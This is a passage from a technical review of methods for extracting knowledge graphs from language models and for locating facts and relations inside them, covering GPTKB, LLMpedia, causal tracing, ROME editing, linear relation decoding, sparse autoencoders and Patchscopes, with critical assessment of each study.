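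Triples about places and people were the most reliable, and those about business and sport the least. Facts about business and sport change often, so some of those answers may be out of date. Politics had the highest share of false triples, 27.3%, and none that were merely plausible. Ghosh and colleagues suggest that the model mirrors polarised political debate. Nothing in the test points specifically to polarisation, and political triples often name an office holder, which a snippet can easily confirm or contradict. The figure for each area is also uncertain, because the sample of roughly 1,000 triples is split across seven areas.

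To see what goes wrong, Ghosh and colleagues drew triples at random until they had 50 that they couldn't verify:

| Faulty part | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | 9 | A British officer called John Stewart who died in 1811 and never existed |
| Relation | 9 | (*Connections*, hasMethod, tt0078588), where the object is the television series' code in a film database |
| Object | 32 | William McKinley, a US president who died in 1901, as the current representative of Ohio's 7th congressional district |

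When an object is wrong, the model has usually given a real name that belongs to a related entity. The faulty relations probably come from the software that merges relations with similar names after extraction, not from the model. If 9 in 50 is typical, this merging accounts for about 4 of the 25 percentage points between the graph's accuracy and 100%. Some of the nine faulty subjects were real but obscure or ambiguous, so those triples may be true.

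### Marriages recorded in one direction

Marriage is mutual, so every spouse triple should have a counterpart with the subject and object swapped. In GPTKB v1.5, which was extracted from GPT-4.1, only 65,339 of the 402,333 spouse triples (16%) have one. The share was under 3% in the first GPTKB. For sibling triples in v1.5, it is slightly higher than for spouses, at 23%.

An extracted graph can lack a fact that the model could state, so Ghosh and colleagues asked GPT-4.1 directly about 100 of the missing reverse spouse relations. It named the right spouse for 9, named someone else for 78 and returned nothing for 13. They conclude that the model "cannot judge relation symmetry".

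The test makes it unlikely that GPT-4.1 knew most of the missing spouses and had just left them out. At a recovery rate of 9%, asking about every missing counterpart would raise the share of two-way marriages from 16% to only about 24%. But a model can fail this test even if it treats marriage as mutual. If many texts say that a certain senator married Jane Smith but hardly any start from Jane Smith, the reversal curse would make it hard for the model to get from her name to the senator's. GPT-4.1 might also answer correctly about a different Jane Smith, since the name is common. A researcher could test whether the model treats marriage as mutual by stating in the prompt that the senator married Jane Smith and then asking whom she married.

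The graph's handling of names adds to the problem. More than half of the nine recovered marriages were already in the graph, with the subject under another name. GPTKB v1.5 identifies entities by name alone, and at least 2% of them are duplicates, such as "Mumbai" and "Bombay". It can also treat different entities with the same name as one. The title character of the musical *Hamilton* is married to Eliza Hamilton, but when the model later described Eliza, it described the historical person. Over 4,000 family triples mix fictional and real people in this way. Some of the original spouse triples are also false, so they have no correct counterpart.

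### Graph edit distance

Researchers began comparing models through their graphs well before GPTKB. Swamy, Romanou and Jaggi (2021), in *Interpreting Language Models Through Knowledge Graph Extraction*, gave BERT-style models sentences from LAMA with a gap, and each model filled the gap with its most likely word. Software for analysing grammar then turned the completed sentences into triples, which formed a separate graph for each model.

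To compare two graphs, they used graph edit distance, the lowest total cost of turning one graph into the other. The permitted edits are adding, deleting or replacing an entity or a link:

$$
\operatorname{GED}(A, B) = \min_{s \in S(A, B)} \; \sum_{e \in s} \operatorname{cost}(e).
$$

Here $S(A, B)$ contains every sequence of edits that turns graph $A$ into graph $B$. Swamy and colleagues counted each edit $e$ as 1. If one graph contains only (Marie Curie, place of birth, Warsaw) and another only (Marie Curie, place of birth, Paris), replacing Warsaw with Paris makes them match, so the distance is 1. Finding the shortest sequence takes too long for large graphs, so the researchers used a faster approximation.

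They trained RoBERTa, a variant of BERT, from scratch and extracted a graph after one, three, five and seven passes through the training text. They then measured the distance from each graph to that of the standard, fully trained RoBERTa, using sentences about places of birth:

| Model | Distance to standard RoBERTa |
|---|---|
| RoBERTa after 1 pass | 141.25 |
| RoBERTa after 3 passes | 135.00 |
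| RoBERTa after 5 passes | 130.50 |
| RoBERTa after 7 passes | 121.50 |
| DistilBERT (a smaller model trained to imitate BERT) | 28.50 |
| BERT | 16.50 |

The graphs came steadily closer to the standard model's, and Swamy and colleagues present this progression as a timeline of acquired knowledge. But much of the early change was grammatical. In another set of sentences, 23 of 40 new objects after one pass were words like "in" and "the", compared with 9 of 40 after three passes.

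Graph edit distance doesn't distinguish learning from other kinds of change. Replacing "Warsaw" with "Warszawa" adds as much distance as replacing it with "Paris", although only the second makes the triple false. The distance also doesn't show which of two graphs is more accurate, and two models that make the same mistakes have a small distance between their graphs. The ranking of models is fragile too. An appendix gives distances of 287 for BERT and 272 for DistilBERT on the same birthplace sentences, which puts DistilBERT closer. Because every model completed the same sentences, the graphs don't show which topics a model would raise by itself.

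### Precision and recall of newer models

Giordano and Razniewski's benchmark in *Beyond Questions* compares models on facts they choose to state, and it also measures what they leave out. They gave 20 models the GPTKB prompt for 500 random Wikipedia subjects and checked the replies against Wikipedia and other web pages. Precision is the share of a model's triples that these pages support, and recall is the share of the pages' facts that the model's triples cover. Four of the models show the range:

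| Model | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Nano | 92.8% | 8.9% | 0.162 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7% | 25.0% | 0.390 |
| GPT-5.4 | 84.4% | 26.4% | 0.402 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 64.0% | 34.9% | 0.452 |

GPT-5 Nano looks the most accurate because it produces so few statements. Accuracy reported without recall, like the 75% for GPT-4.1, can therefore favour a model that produces few statements over one with more knowledge. Low recall can also have causes other than missing knowledge. GPT-5.4, for example, returned an empty list for 32 of 100 people, which Giordano and Razniewski think may be a side effect of safety training.

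Recall and precision also depend on the settings. With more reasoning effort, Claude Opus 4.6's recall rose from 17.2% to 30.6%, while its precision fell from 85.3% to 76.9%. Asking GPT-5.4 for more triples per subject had a similar effect. Two graphs are comparable only if the researchers used the same prompt and settings for both.

Giordano and Razniewski also asked three models about 100 things that don't exist, such as the "Helios Prize for Digital Arts". GPT-5.4 generated claims about 22 of them, DeepSeek V3.2 about 43 and Llama 4 Scout about 91.

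### LLMpedia: articles instead of triples

People mostly read a model's knowledge as prose, so *LLMpedia* (Saeed and Razniewski, 2026) had models write encyclopedia articles without access to documents. The procedure is much like GPTKB's and also starts from Vannevar Bush, but the links in each article supply the next subjects. GPT-5-mini wrote about a million articles, and Llama 3.3 70B and DeepSeek-V3 wrote about 120,000 each.

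A judge model checks an article by picking out up to ten factual claims, comparing each with the Wikipedia article on the same subject, and labeling it true, false or unverifiable. In a random sample of 1,000 of GPT-5-mini's articles, Wikipedia covered 567 of the subjects. The judge labeled 68.4% of the claims in those 567 articles true, 1.2% false and 30.5% unverifiable.

| Links from the seed | Subjects in Wikipedia | True | False | Unverifiable |
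|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 94.0% | 2.0% | 4.0% |
| 2 | 92% | 84.6% | 1.1% | 14.4% |
| 3 | 84% | 80.3% | 0.6% | 19.1% |
| 4 | 67% | 72.6% | 1.4% | 26.0% |
| 5 | 55.5% | 69.0% | 1.2% | 29.8% |
| 6 | 51% | 56.0% | 1.0% | 43.0% |

Saeed and Razniewski argue that the model doesn't make more false claims about remote subjects, and that the evidence covers less of the model's knowledge about them. The table is equally consistent with more made-up claims about those subjects. A Wikipedia article on a minor official is unlikely to contradict an invented detail about that person's schooling, so the judge would call the detail unverifiable. For 311 subjects without a Wikipedia article, the researchers found other reliable web pages, which confirmed 57.6% of the claims and left 41.8% unverifiable. To settle the question, someone would have to research a sample of the unverifiable claims in more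 depth.

The three models also wrote about very different subjects. All three covered only 7.3% of the subjects in their first 120,000 articles. Saeed and Razniewski interpret this as a real difference in knowledge, but the method probably explains some of it, since Giordano and Razniewski found that repeated runs of one model also share rather few names. A fairer test would give every model the same list of subjects.

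The instructions also affect what a model writes. Saeed and Razniewski had the models write about contested topics from left-leaning, conservative and neutral points of view. On Dutch colonisation in Southeast Asia, the left-leaning articles used words like "exploitation" and "plunder" more often, while the conservative ones emphasized development more. The precision of the claims differed by at most 3.6 percentage points between viewpoints, so the same model can produce encyclopedias that are about equally accurate but select different facts.

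## Finding where facts and relations are held inside the network

An extracted graph records what a model outputs, but not which parts of the network produced it. To study those parts, researchers use triples to label experiments on the model. They can keep the relation fixed and change the subject, for example by replacing Miles Davis with Carol Jantsch in a sentence about the instrument each plays. The answer should change from trumpet to tuba, and researchers look for parts of the network that change with it. They can also keep Miles Davis and change the relation from instrument to place of birth. A part that responds to one relation across many subjects may help process that relation, while a part that responds to Miles Davis under every relation may represent him.

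However, changing the triple also changes the words of the prompt, so a part of the network may respond to the phrase "was born in" rather than to the relation. Researchers can partly separate the two by wording each triple in several ways.

### Knowledge neurons

A feed-forward layer multiplies the hidden state $h$ by one matrix, applies a simple function called gelu, which pushes most negative numbers close to zero, and multiplies the result by a second matrix:

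$$\operatorname{FFN}(h) = \operatorname{gelu}(hW_1)\,W_2.$$

In a feed-forward layer, each intermediate number after gelu is a neuron. The layer's first matrix determines which patterns in the hidden state activate a neuron, and the second determines what an active neuron adds to the hidden state. *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers* (Dai, Dong and colleagues, 2021) therefore treats the layer as a memory. For instance, a question about Ireland's capital might activate a few neurons that make "Dublin" more likely.

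They looked for such neurons in BERT-base, using ParaRel's paraphrased templates for 34 relations. For each fact, they followed four steps:

1. Write the fact as several sentences with a gap, such as "The capital of Ireland is ___".
2. For each sentence, raise one neuron from zero to its normal value in 20 small steps, and add up the effect on the probability of the correct answer.
3. Keep the neurons that score at least a fifth as high as the best one.
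4. Of these, keep only the neurons that recur in most of the fact's sentences (about 70%), since neurons that respond to particular wordings should drop out.

If $\bar{w}$ is the neuron's normal value and $P$ is the probability of the correct answer, the score in step 2 approximates

$$\operatorname{Attr}(w) = \bar{w}\int_0^1 \frac{\partial P(\alpha\bar{w})}{\partial w}\,d\alpha.$$

With everything else held fixed, this equals the amount by which the probability would fall if someone set the neuron to zero.

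The procedure found an average of 4.13 neurons per fact, out of about 37,000 in the network. Setting them to zero lowered the probability of the correct answer by 29% on average, and doubling them raised it by 31%. Two facts with the same relation shared an average of 1.23 of these neurons, compared with 0.09 for two facts with different relations. Some of the neurons therefore seem to correspond to the relation rather than the subject.

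Dai and colleagues adjusted the cut-off in step 4 until the average for each relation was between two and five neurons, so the figure of 4.13 doesn't mean that BERT stores a fact in about four neurons. Setting the neurons to zero left most of the correct answer's probability intact, so other parts of the network must contribute. The researchers examined neurons only at the gap, where the model produces its answer, so some of them may help to output the word "Dublin" without holding the fact about Ireland.

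A small effect on other facts is not enough to show that a neuron is specific to one fact. *Identifying Multi-modal Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers via Two-stage Filtering* (2025) compares methods for finding knowledge neurons in models that process both images and text. The method whose neurons disturbed other knowledge least was also less effective at suppressing the target knowledge, so those neurons may simply have had little effect on anything.

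### Causal tracing

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, examined an earlier stage of the computation, in models that predict the next token. Their version of patching, causal tracing, damages the model's information about the subject and then repairs one hidden state at a time. For "The Space Needle is in downtown ___", it takes three runs:

1. The model processes the sentence normally and predicts "Seattle", and the researchers save every hidden state.
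2. The researchers add random noise to the numbers that represent "Space Needle" before the first layer. The model can no longer identify the building reliably, and the probability of "Seattle" falls.
3. They repeat the noisy run but restore one saved hidden state, at one token and one layer. If the probability of "Seattle" recovers, that state carries information that matters for the answer.

The effect of a hidden state $h$ on the correct object $o$ is the difference between the last two runs:

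$$\operatorname{IE}(h) = P_{\text{noise, } h \text{ restored}}(o) - P_{\text{noise}}(o).$$

Meng and colleagues averaged this over 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL. The noise lowered the probability of the correct answer by 18.6 percentage points, and restoring a single hidden state, at layer 15 on the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 of them. The researchers had expected the states just before the answer to matter, but not one so early in the sentence.

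At that token, restoring the output of feed-forward layers recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention. When Meng and colleagues restored early hidden states but kept the later feed-forward layers damaged, the early states lost their effect. They concluded that feed-forward layers in the middle of the network recall facts about the subject, and that attention in later layers copies the result to the end of the sentence.

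They then tested this by changing the weights of one middle layer, using a method called ROME (Rank-One Model Editing). ROME treats the layer's second matrix $W$ as a memory that returns a list of numbers $v$ for each input $k$. To move the Space Needle to Paris, it computes the input $k_*$ that represents the building and an output $v_*$ that leads the model to predict "Paris". It then finds a new matrix $\hat{W}$ for which

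$$\hat{W}k_* = v_*,$$

while changing the layer's other outputs as little as possible. After such edits, GPT-2 XL gave the new answer in 99.8% of 10,000 test cases. Meng and colleagues took this as support for their account of where the model stores facts.

### Whether a successful edit confirms the location

Most of that evidence consists of averages, and Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, checked individual facts. They traced 652 facts that GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, could state. ROME normally edits this model at layer 6, but many facts had their strongest tracing effects in layers 1–3 or 16–20. The researchers then edited each fact at nine different layers. They scored an edit by how far it raised the probability $p$ of the new, false answer, as a share of the largest possible rise:

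$$\text{rewrite score} = \frac{p_{\text{after}} - p_{\text{before}}}{1 - p_{\text{before}}}.$$

The layer where tracing finds a fact is not necessarily the best place to edit it. The correlation between tracing effect and edit success was slightly negative at layer 6 (−0.13) and close to zero at most other layers. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in edit success, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%.

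There was little variation left to explain, since the average rewrite score was above 96% at every tested layer except the last. But Hase and colleagues also tried other editing methods and goals, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it. In these tests, the choice of layer explained only 58.5% of the variation on average, yet the tracing effect still added at most 3.2 percentage points.

They suggest that an edit at one layer can override what other layers contribute, because every layer adds to the same hidden state. On this view, tracing could correctly show where the information is during the computation without showing where an edit can change the answer, so it could be no help in choosing a layer to edit.

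Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, developed a way to find the best possible edit at a given location. In their example, the best edits at random locations could be as effective as retraining the whole model. They conclude that a successful edit is little or no evidence that the edited location encodes the behaviour. If so, ROME's success doesn't support the claim about middle layers, leaving the tracing results as the only evidence for it.

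Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanistic Unlearning*, agree that causal tracing is a poor guide to editing but defend a different way of locating facts. They argue that causal tracing ranks parts of the network by their effect on the output, and so tends to rank parts that pass on an answer above those that look it up. To find the lookup layers, they trained classifiers to predict an athlete's sport from each layer's hidden states and chose the layers where accuracy rose quickly.

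Guo and colleagues then changed which sport the model associated with selected athletes by retraining only the feed-forward parts of those layers. The old answers were harder to recover with multiple-choice questions or further training than after edits based on causal tracing. Editing randomly chosen parts with the same number of weights worked less well, and this comparison makes the evidence stronger than a single successful edit would. But they used ordinary retraining at each location, so a better editing method might have worked as well elsewhere. Later research on what else changes when someone edits a fact provides a separate test of these methods.

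### Relations as linear maps

Even a correct location wouldn't explain how the network gets from Miles Davis to the trumpet. Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues (2023), in *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, fixed the relation and tested whether one formula could convert any subject's hidden state into a prediction of the object:

$$o \approx \beta W_r s + b_r.$$

Here $s$ is the hidden state at the subject's last token in an earlier layer, and $o$ is the final-layer hidden state from which the model predicts the object. The matrix $W_r$ and vector $b_r$ are specific to the relation $r$, and $\beta$ is a scaling factor. The formula represents a relation as an operation that works on any suitable subject, whereas a knowledge graph represents it as a label on a link.

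Hernandez and colleagues computed $W_r$ and $b_r$ from the model itself, without training anything. Let $F(s)$ be the model's own computation from $s$ to $o$. For an example subject $s_i$, the Jacobian $J_i$ is a matrix that records how much each number in $o$ changes when each number in $s$ changes slightly. Close to that subject, the model's computation is roughly

$$F(s) \approx F(s_i) + J_i(s - s_i).$$

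Averaging over eight examples gives

$$W_r = \frac{1}{8}\sum_{i=1}^{8} J_i, \qquad b_r = \frac{1}{8}\sum_{i=1}^{8}\big(F(s_i) - J_i s_i\big).$$

This underestimates how much $o$ changes from one subject to another, so the researchers set $\beta$ above 1 to compensate.

Hernandez and colleagues tested the formula on 47 relations in GPT-J, using only facts that the model stated correctly. Their main measure, called faithfulness, is the share of new subjects for which the formula predicts the same first token as the full model. For 48% of the relations, the formula matched the model on most subjects. For the chief executives of companies, neither the formula nor any other linear method they tried matched the model on more than 6% of subjects, although GPT-J could name the chief executives of 69 companies. Most of the relations with the lowest scores have names of people or companies as their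 objects. The researchers suggest that there are too many such names for the model to encode them linearly in a single layer.

A formula can match the model's answers without resembling its computation. To test this, they ran the formula backwards. If Cat Stevens leads to the output state $o'$ for "guitar", the change that should make the model predict "guitar" for Miles Davis is

$$\Delta s = W_r^{-1}(o' - o),$$

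where the researchers used an approximate inverse. These changes succeeded more often for relations with higher faithfulness (a correlation of 0.84). This pattern is better evidence than successful edits alone, but it was much weaker when the researchers chose the layer and other settings to maximise faithfulness instead of the success of the edits.

The formula can also reveal facts that a model encodes but doesn't output. Hernandez and colleagues wrote prompts that contained a false sentence twice, such as one naming Oslo as England's capital, followed by the same sentence with its ending left off. GPT-J's top prediction was correct for 2% of 11,891 such prompts. The formula ranked the correct answer first for 54% when applied to the hidden state at the subject.

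### Why some relations are more linear

Later tests confirmed that the formula matches the model much better for some relations than for others. In *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation*, Rohweder, Mülthaler and colleagues (2026) found that it agreed with OLMo-3-7B, a newer open model, on 87.5% of countries' capitals but only 7.5% of people's fathers. They proposed that the difference comes largely from which information is already prominent in a subject's hidden state, regardless of the question.

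To test this, they used the prompt "[S] is known for", which mentions no particular relation. They computed a linear readout of each subject's hidden state from this prompt and checked how highly the readout ranked the answer the model gives when asked about the relation. Relations whose answers ranked higher tended to have higher faithfulness, with a rank correlation of 0.74 across 28 relations. Across seven models, the correlation ranged from 0.43 to 0.74. The simpler logit lens predicted faithfulness better in three of them, though only marginally in one. A country's hidden state apparently makes its capital prominent, but a person's hidden state seldom does this for their father.

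Rohweder and colleagues also kept the subjects fixed and varied the relation. They chose 22 countries whose capital is not the largest city, and split the formula for each relation into its constant part, $b_r$, and the part that depends on the subject, $\beta W_r s$. Then they combined parts from different relations:

| Parts of the formula | Correct capitals | Correct largest cities |
|---|---|---|
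| Both parts from the same relation | 12 of 22 | 12 of 22 |
| Subject part from the other relation | 12 of 22 | 8 of 22 |
| Constant part alone | 0 of 22 | 0 of 22 |

The constant part mostly determined which relation the formula answered, and the subject parts were largely interchangeable. This casts some doubt on the idea that each relation has its own matrix. But both relations link a country to a city, and the other tested pair, an athlete's sport and playing position, is also closely related. A less similar pair, such as capitals and currencies, would be a harder test.

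The scoring also has weaknesses. OLMo's first token for a person's university was "University" for 54 of 91 people, and the formula is marked correct for predicting the same word. Some failures occur because the model misidentifies a name. For the star "rho01 Cnc", the readout's top associations included "machining" and "manufacturing", because CNC also stands for computerized numerical control. A low score therefore doesn't always mean that the model computes the relation non-linearly.

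### Knowledge circuits

A linear formula leaves out the parts of the network between the subject and the answer. Yao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge Circuits in Pretrained Transformers*, looked for the connections between those parts. They treated the model as a graph whose nodes are feed-forward layers and attention heads, the units that run in parallel within an attention layer. This graph describes the network's components, while a knowledge graph describes facts about the world.

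For a prompt such as "The official language of France is", they went through the connections one by one, replaced what each carried with zero, and measured the effect on the correct answer:

$$S(e) = \log P(o \mid s,r) - \log P_{\text{without } e}(o \mid s,r).$$

If the loss $S(e)$ was below a threshold, they removed the connection $e$ for good. What remained was the knowledge circuit. They built circuits for 14 relations in GPT-2 Medium from facts that the model could answer, then tested each circuit alone on other facts with the same relation. An answer counted as correct if it was among the ten most probable tokens:

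| Relation | Full model | Circuit alone |
|---|---|---|
| Language of a country | 16% | 75% |
| Native language of a person | 50% | 76% |
| Country of a landmark | 16% | 36% |
| Capital city | 0% | 0% |
| Colour of the inside of a fruit | 93% | 13% |
| Average of all 14 relations | 44% | 47% |

Random circuits of the same size scored zero. In the circuits they identified, Yao and colleagues found "relation heads", which attend to the words for the relation, and "mover heads", which carry information from the subject to the last token. The mover heads fit Meng and colleagues' account, in which attention copies a recalled fact to the end of the sentence.

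Several circuits outperformed the full model, which Yao and colleagues attribute to the removal of noise from other components. But a circuit that gives the right language for 75% of countries can't be an accurate account of a model that does so for 16%. The selection of connections may have favoured common answers, much as trained prompts did. A circuit that ranked the same ten major languages first for every country could score well. Researchers could test for this by checking how much a circuit's predictions change with the country.

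### Sparse autoencoders

Single neurons are hard to label because one neuron often takes part in several unrelated concepts. A sparse autoencoder looks for better units by rewriting a hidden state $h$ as a much longer list of features, $z$, most of which are zero. A second step rebuilds the hidden state from them:

$$\hat{h} = b + Dz.$$

Each column of the matrix $D$ is the list of numbers that one feature adds to the hidden state. Training commonly minimises

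$$\|h - \hat{h}\|_2^2 + \lambda\|z\|_1,$$

where the first term penalises inaccurate reconstruction and the second penalises the total activity of the features. The constant $\lambda$ sets the balance. Researchers then label a feature by examining the texts that activate it.

A sparse autoencoder's training objective includes nothing about relations, so there may be no single feature for "place of birth". *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026) reviews 138 studies and describes two common complications. Training can split one concept among several features, and a specialised feature can take over part of a broader one. The hidden state may therefore contain information about a city even when the "city" feature is inactive. In some tests, features from a model with randomised weights received interpretability scores similar to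 those from a trained model.

Changing a feature to see whether the answer changes is a stronger test, but it can also mislead. Replacing the whole hidden state with its reconstruction introduces errors unrelated to the feature. Researchers can avoid this by adding only the intended change, $D(z' - z)$, to the original hidden state. Lamsiyah and colleagues warn that even then, the change may alter the answer through a route the model doesn't normally use.

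### AlignSAE

Yang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *AlignSAE*, start from a list of relations and train a sparse autoencoder to reserve one feature for each. The remaining features are free to represent everything else in the hidden state. Training begins with an ordinary autoencoder and then adds three terms that use labelled questions:

$$L = L_{\text{rebuild}} + 0.001\,L_{\text{sparse}} + L_{\text{align}} + 0.01\,L_{\text{separate}} + 0.5\,L_{\text{answer}}.$$

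| Term | What it penalises |
|---|---|
| $L_{\text{rebuild}}$ | Inaccurate reconstruction of the hidden state |
| $L_{\text{sparse}}$ | Too much feature activity |
| $L_{\text{align}}$ | Low activity of the correct relation's feature compared with the other reserved features |
| $L_{\text{separate}}$ | Correlation between reserved and free features |
| $L_{\text{answer}}$ | Failure to predict the start of the answer from the reserved feature |

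In the first experiment, Yang and colleagues trained GPT-2, a model with 124 million parameters, on invented biographies of 1,000 people. The biographies covered six relations: birth date, birth city, university, major, employer and work city. They then froze the model and trained an autoencoder with six reserved and 10,000 free features on each of its 12 layers.

At layer 6, which gave the best results, the correct reserved feature was the most active one for every test question with a familiar wording and for 91.2% of questions with new wordings. At the first layer, it was the most active for only 23.8% of the test questions, compared with about 17% expected by chance.

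Yang and colleagues also tested whether the features could control the answer. They asked for a person's birth date, for example, but added the "university" feature's direction to the hidden state:

$$h' = h + \alpha v_{\text{university}}.$$

In one case, the answer changed from "24, March, 1964" to "Wesleyan University", which was correct for that person. The paper's abstract gives the success rate of such swaps as 94.8%, but its detailed results for layer 6 give 84.7% at a strength of $\alpha = 2$. Success fell to 23% at $\alpha = 10$. Many failed swaps still produced the right kind of answer but the wrong one, such as a different university.

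The added terms were necessary. Swaps succeeded only 5.3% of the time without the alignment term, and only 4.6% without the term that separates reserved from free features. Without the answer-prediction term, swaps still succeeded 72% of the time, but only at a strength of 100.

The second experiment used 20 relations and questions that combine two of them, such as "Who is the friend of the mentor of Barbara?" GPT-2 had to name the intermediate person and then the final one. The correct reserved feature was the most active at both steps in every case, yet swapping a relation produced the right new answer at most 7.86% of the time. With a standard autoencoder, the rate was at most about 2.7%. Yang and colleagues attribute the low rate to changing only one position in one layer, when the second answer depends on information from many positions.

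Another test used 91 relations from Freebase. The correct feature was the most active 95.6% of the time on average, and 75.7% of the time with new wordings or people. This test covered recognition but not swapping.

The main limitation, which Yang and colleagues acknowledge, is that the one-to-one match between relations and features is "a product of the supervised training objective" and need not reflect how GPT-2 organises relations. The alignment term rewards the autoencoder for putting each relation in its own feature, so the match is not a discovery about GPT-2. The result does show that a simple readout can recover the relation from the hidden state. This is a modest finding, because the relation is already stated in the question, and it doesn't show where the model holds the answer.

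The successful swaps are more informative because the "university" direction is the same for everyone, so it can't contain each person's university. GPT-2 must supply that from its own weights after the added direction changes which relation it responds to. This is good evidence that the direction affects how the model retrieves facts, but not that the model normally uses it.

Training with a deliberately unnatural list of relations could test how much of the close match is due to the training itself. For example, one feature might stand for the birth dates of people whose names begin with A to M and the employers of everyone else. If training produced equally clean features for this list, then clean features would not be evidence that GPT-2 divides relations the way the ontology does.

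## Drawing graphs of a model's internal activity

Methods that use knowledge neurons, linear maps or reserved features all start from a relation the researcher has chosen. Other methods graph a model's activity on a particular text, which can reveal connections nobody thought to test. These graphs look alike, but depending on the method, an edge may show a fact that the model put into words, that two features were active in the same sentence, or an estimate of how strongly one feature influenced another.

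### Putting hidden states into words

Bronzini, Nicolini and colleagues (2024), in *Unveiling LLMs*, wanted to know which facts a model represents while it judges whether a claim is true. They gave the 7-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 2 1,000 claims on general topics and 400 about climate change. Their procedure has five steps:

1. The model reads a claim, such as "Empress Matilda moved to Germany as a child", and outputs a verdict with supporting facts. The researchers save its hidden states at every layer.
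2. For one layer, they add up the hidden states at the last token of each noun and verb in the claim. The sum is a single list of numbers that stands for the whole claim.
3. They start a second run of the same model. Its prompt contains three solved examples, followed by the letter "x" where the next claim should be. They overwrite the numbers that represent "x" with the sum from step 2.
4. The model continues as if "x" were a claim, and outputs a verdict and a list of facts.
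5. Software rewrites each fact as a triple, so that BornIn(Empress Matilda, England) becomes (Empress Matilda, BornIn, England).

Repeating steps 2 to 5 for each layer gives a series of graphs. For the claim about Matilda, the content changed as follows:

| Layer | Content of the second run's output |
|---|---|
| 4 | Mary Queen of Scots was a queen from Scotland |
| 7 | Empress Matilda was born in England |
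| 10 | Matilda was the daughter of Henry I |
| 16 | Matilda moved to Germany |
| 20 | Empress Theodora lived in Byzantium |
| 24 | A request for clarification, with no facts |

Other claims followed a similar pattern. Layers 1 to 3 produced a usable list of facts in 40% of runs, and layer 4 did so in 75%. Layers 5 to 21 gave the fullest information, first about the claim's subject and later about the point at issue. From layer 27 on, over 90% of the outputs were unusable, and many were about the Beatles, who appear in the last solved example.

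Bronzini and colleagues suggest that the last layers may contain few facts, but these layers may instead hold facts that their method can't decode. The method inserts every hidden state at the model's input, where a state from a late layer is very unlike what the first layer normally receives. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, warns that inserting a foreign hidden state can distort or lose what it contains.

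The graphs are also a doubtful explanation of the model's verdicts. When the model judged a general claim false, the second runs gave the same verdict at only 14% of layers on average, though unusable outputs may account for some of the disagreement. The model also judged only 58.1% of the general claims correctly, less than the 72.6% it would have scored by always answering "true".

### What the second run adds

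Researchers call this way of decoding hidden states Patchscopes. Its main risk is that the decoding model's own knowledge can override the information in the hidden state. In *Faithful-Patchscopes*, Gong, Yang and colleagues (2026) took the hidden state for "broccoli" from a sentence about purple broccoli and inserted it into a question about whether "x" is green or purple. The model answered "green". In four models, faithfulness to the original sentence was 18.84% lower on average for things with a strong usual colour than for other things.

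Their correction runs the question again with the plain word "broccoli" in place of "x", which reveals what the model would answer without the hidden state. It then adjusts the score of each possible answer:

$$
\text{score} = (1+\alpha)\,\ell_{\text{patched}} - \alpha\,\ell_{\text{plain}},
$$

where the two $\ell$ terms are the scores with and without the inserted state, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the correction. This improved results by up to 33%.

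The colour example is a mild case because the hidden state did contain the right answer. In *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025) tested whether decoding can produce facts that the hidden state lacks. They trained one copy of Llama 3.1 8B on invented people and used it to decode hidden states from a copy that had never seen them. The decoder correctly answered 24% to 50% of the questions about these people, depending on the attribute. Some correct answers were probably lucky guesses, because each attribute had at most ten possible values and the test accepted a correct answer from any of many attempts. But the facts can't have come from the hidden states. When only the model under study had learned about a set of invented people, decoding recovered none of their attributes.

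Li and colleagues also asked Llama questions made from ordinary triples, such as one linking a country to its currency, and gave it the original text instead of a hidden state. Llama answered 64% correctly, compared with 38% for Patchscopes. A decoder may therefore need only the subject's name from the hidden state, because it can supply the rest from its own knowledge.

The same could have happened with the claim "Bojack Horseman's creator is also American". From layer 6, the decoded graphs name the creator of this television series, Raphael Bob-Waksberg, although the claim doesn't. Both runs used the same model, so the fact does seem to be part of that model's knowledge. But the first run may have passed on only the name of the series, and the second may have retrieved its creator. The triple about Matilda's move to Germany is even weaker evidence, because it repeats the claim. Bronzini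 and colleagues acknowledge that they had no correct answers to compare the decoded facts with.

As *Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models* (2026) points out, decoding "Paris" from a hidden state, even faithfully, is evidence that the state encodes Paris, not that the model endorses it as the answer.

### Features that occur together

*Domain-Filtered Knowledge Graphs from Sparse Autoencoder Features* (Winnicki, Gnanasekaran and Darve, 2026) avoids the second run. The nodes of its graphs are features from sparse autoencoders for Google's Gemma 2, with about 65,000 features at each of layers 20 and 21. A single sentence can activate thousands of features, many of which respond to punctuation or to textbook prose in general.

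To find the features specific to biology, they ran the model on a biology textbook and two others, on world history and geology. They gave a higher rank to features that were more active in the biology book than in the others, or whose activity was concentrated in particular parts of it, and kept the top 30,000. An automated judge then checked whether each feature's description fitted the sentences that activated it, whether the concept belonged to biology, and whether it fitted the biology book better than the other two.

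The first graph links features at the same layer that tend to occur together. A feature counts as present in a sentence if its strongest activation there exceeds a threshold. If $C_{ab}$ is the number of sentences that contain both $a$ and $b$, and $C_{aa}$ and $C_{bb}$ are the numbers that contain each of them, the strength of the link is

$$
J_{ab} = \frac{C_{ab}}{C_{aa} + C_{bb} - C_{ab}}.
$$

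This is the Jaccard similarity again, applied to sets of sentences. Suppose a feature for lungs is present in 40 sentences, one for oxygen in 60, and both in 20. The link between them has a strength of $20/(40+60-20) = 0.25$. Dividing by the number of sentences that contain at least one of the two features keeps very common features from dominating the graph, which includes only each feature's strongest links.

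### Links between layers and their labels

The second graph has arrows from features at layer 20 to features at layer 21. It uses a transcoder, a network that resembles a sparse autoencoder but predicts how the hidden state changes between the two layers. Each of its roughly 16,000 units detects one pattern in the hidden state and adds another. For a given sentence, the arrow from feature $a$ to feature $b$ has the weight

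$$
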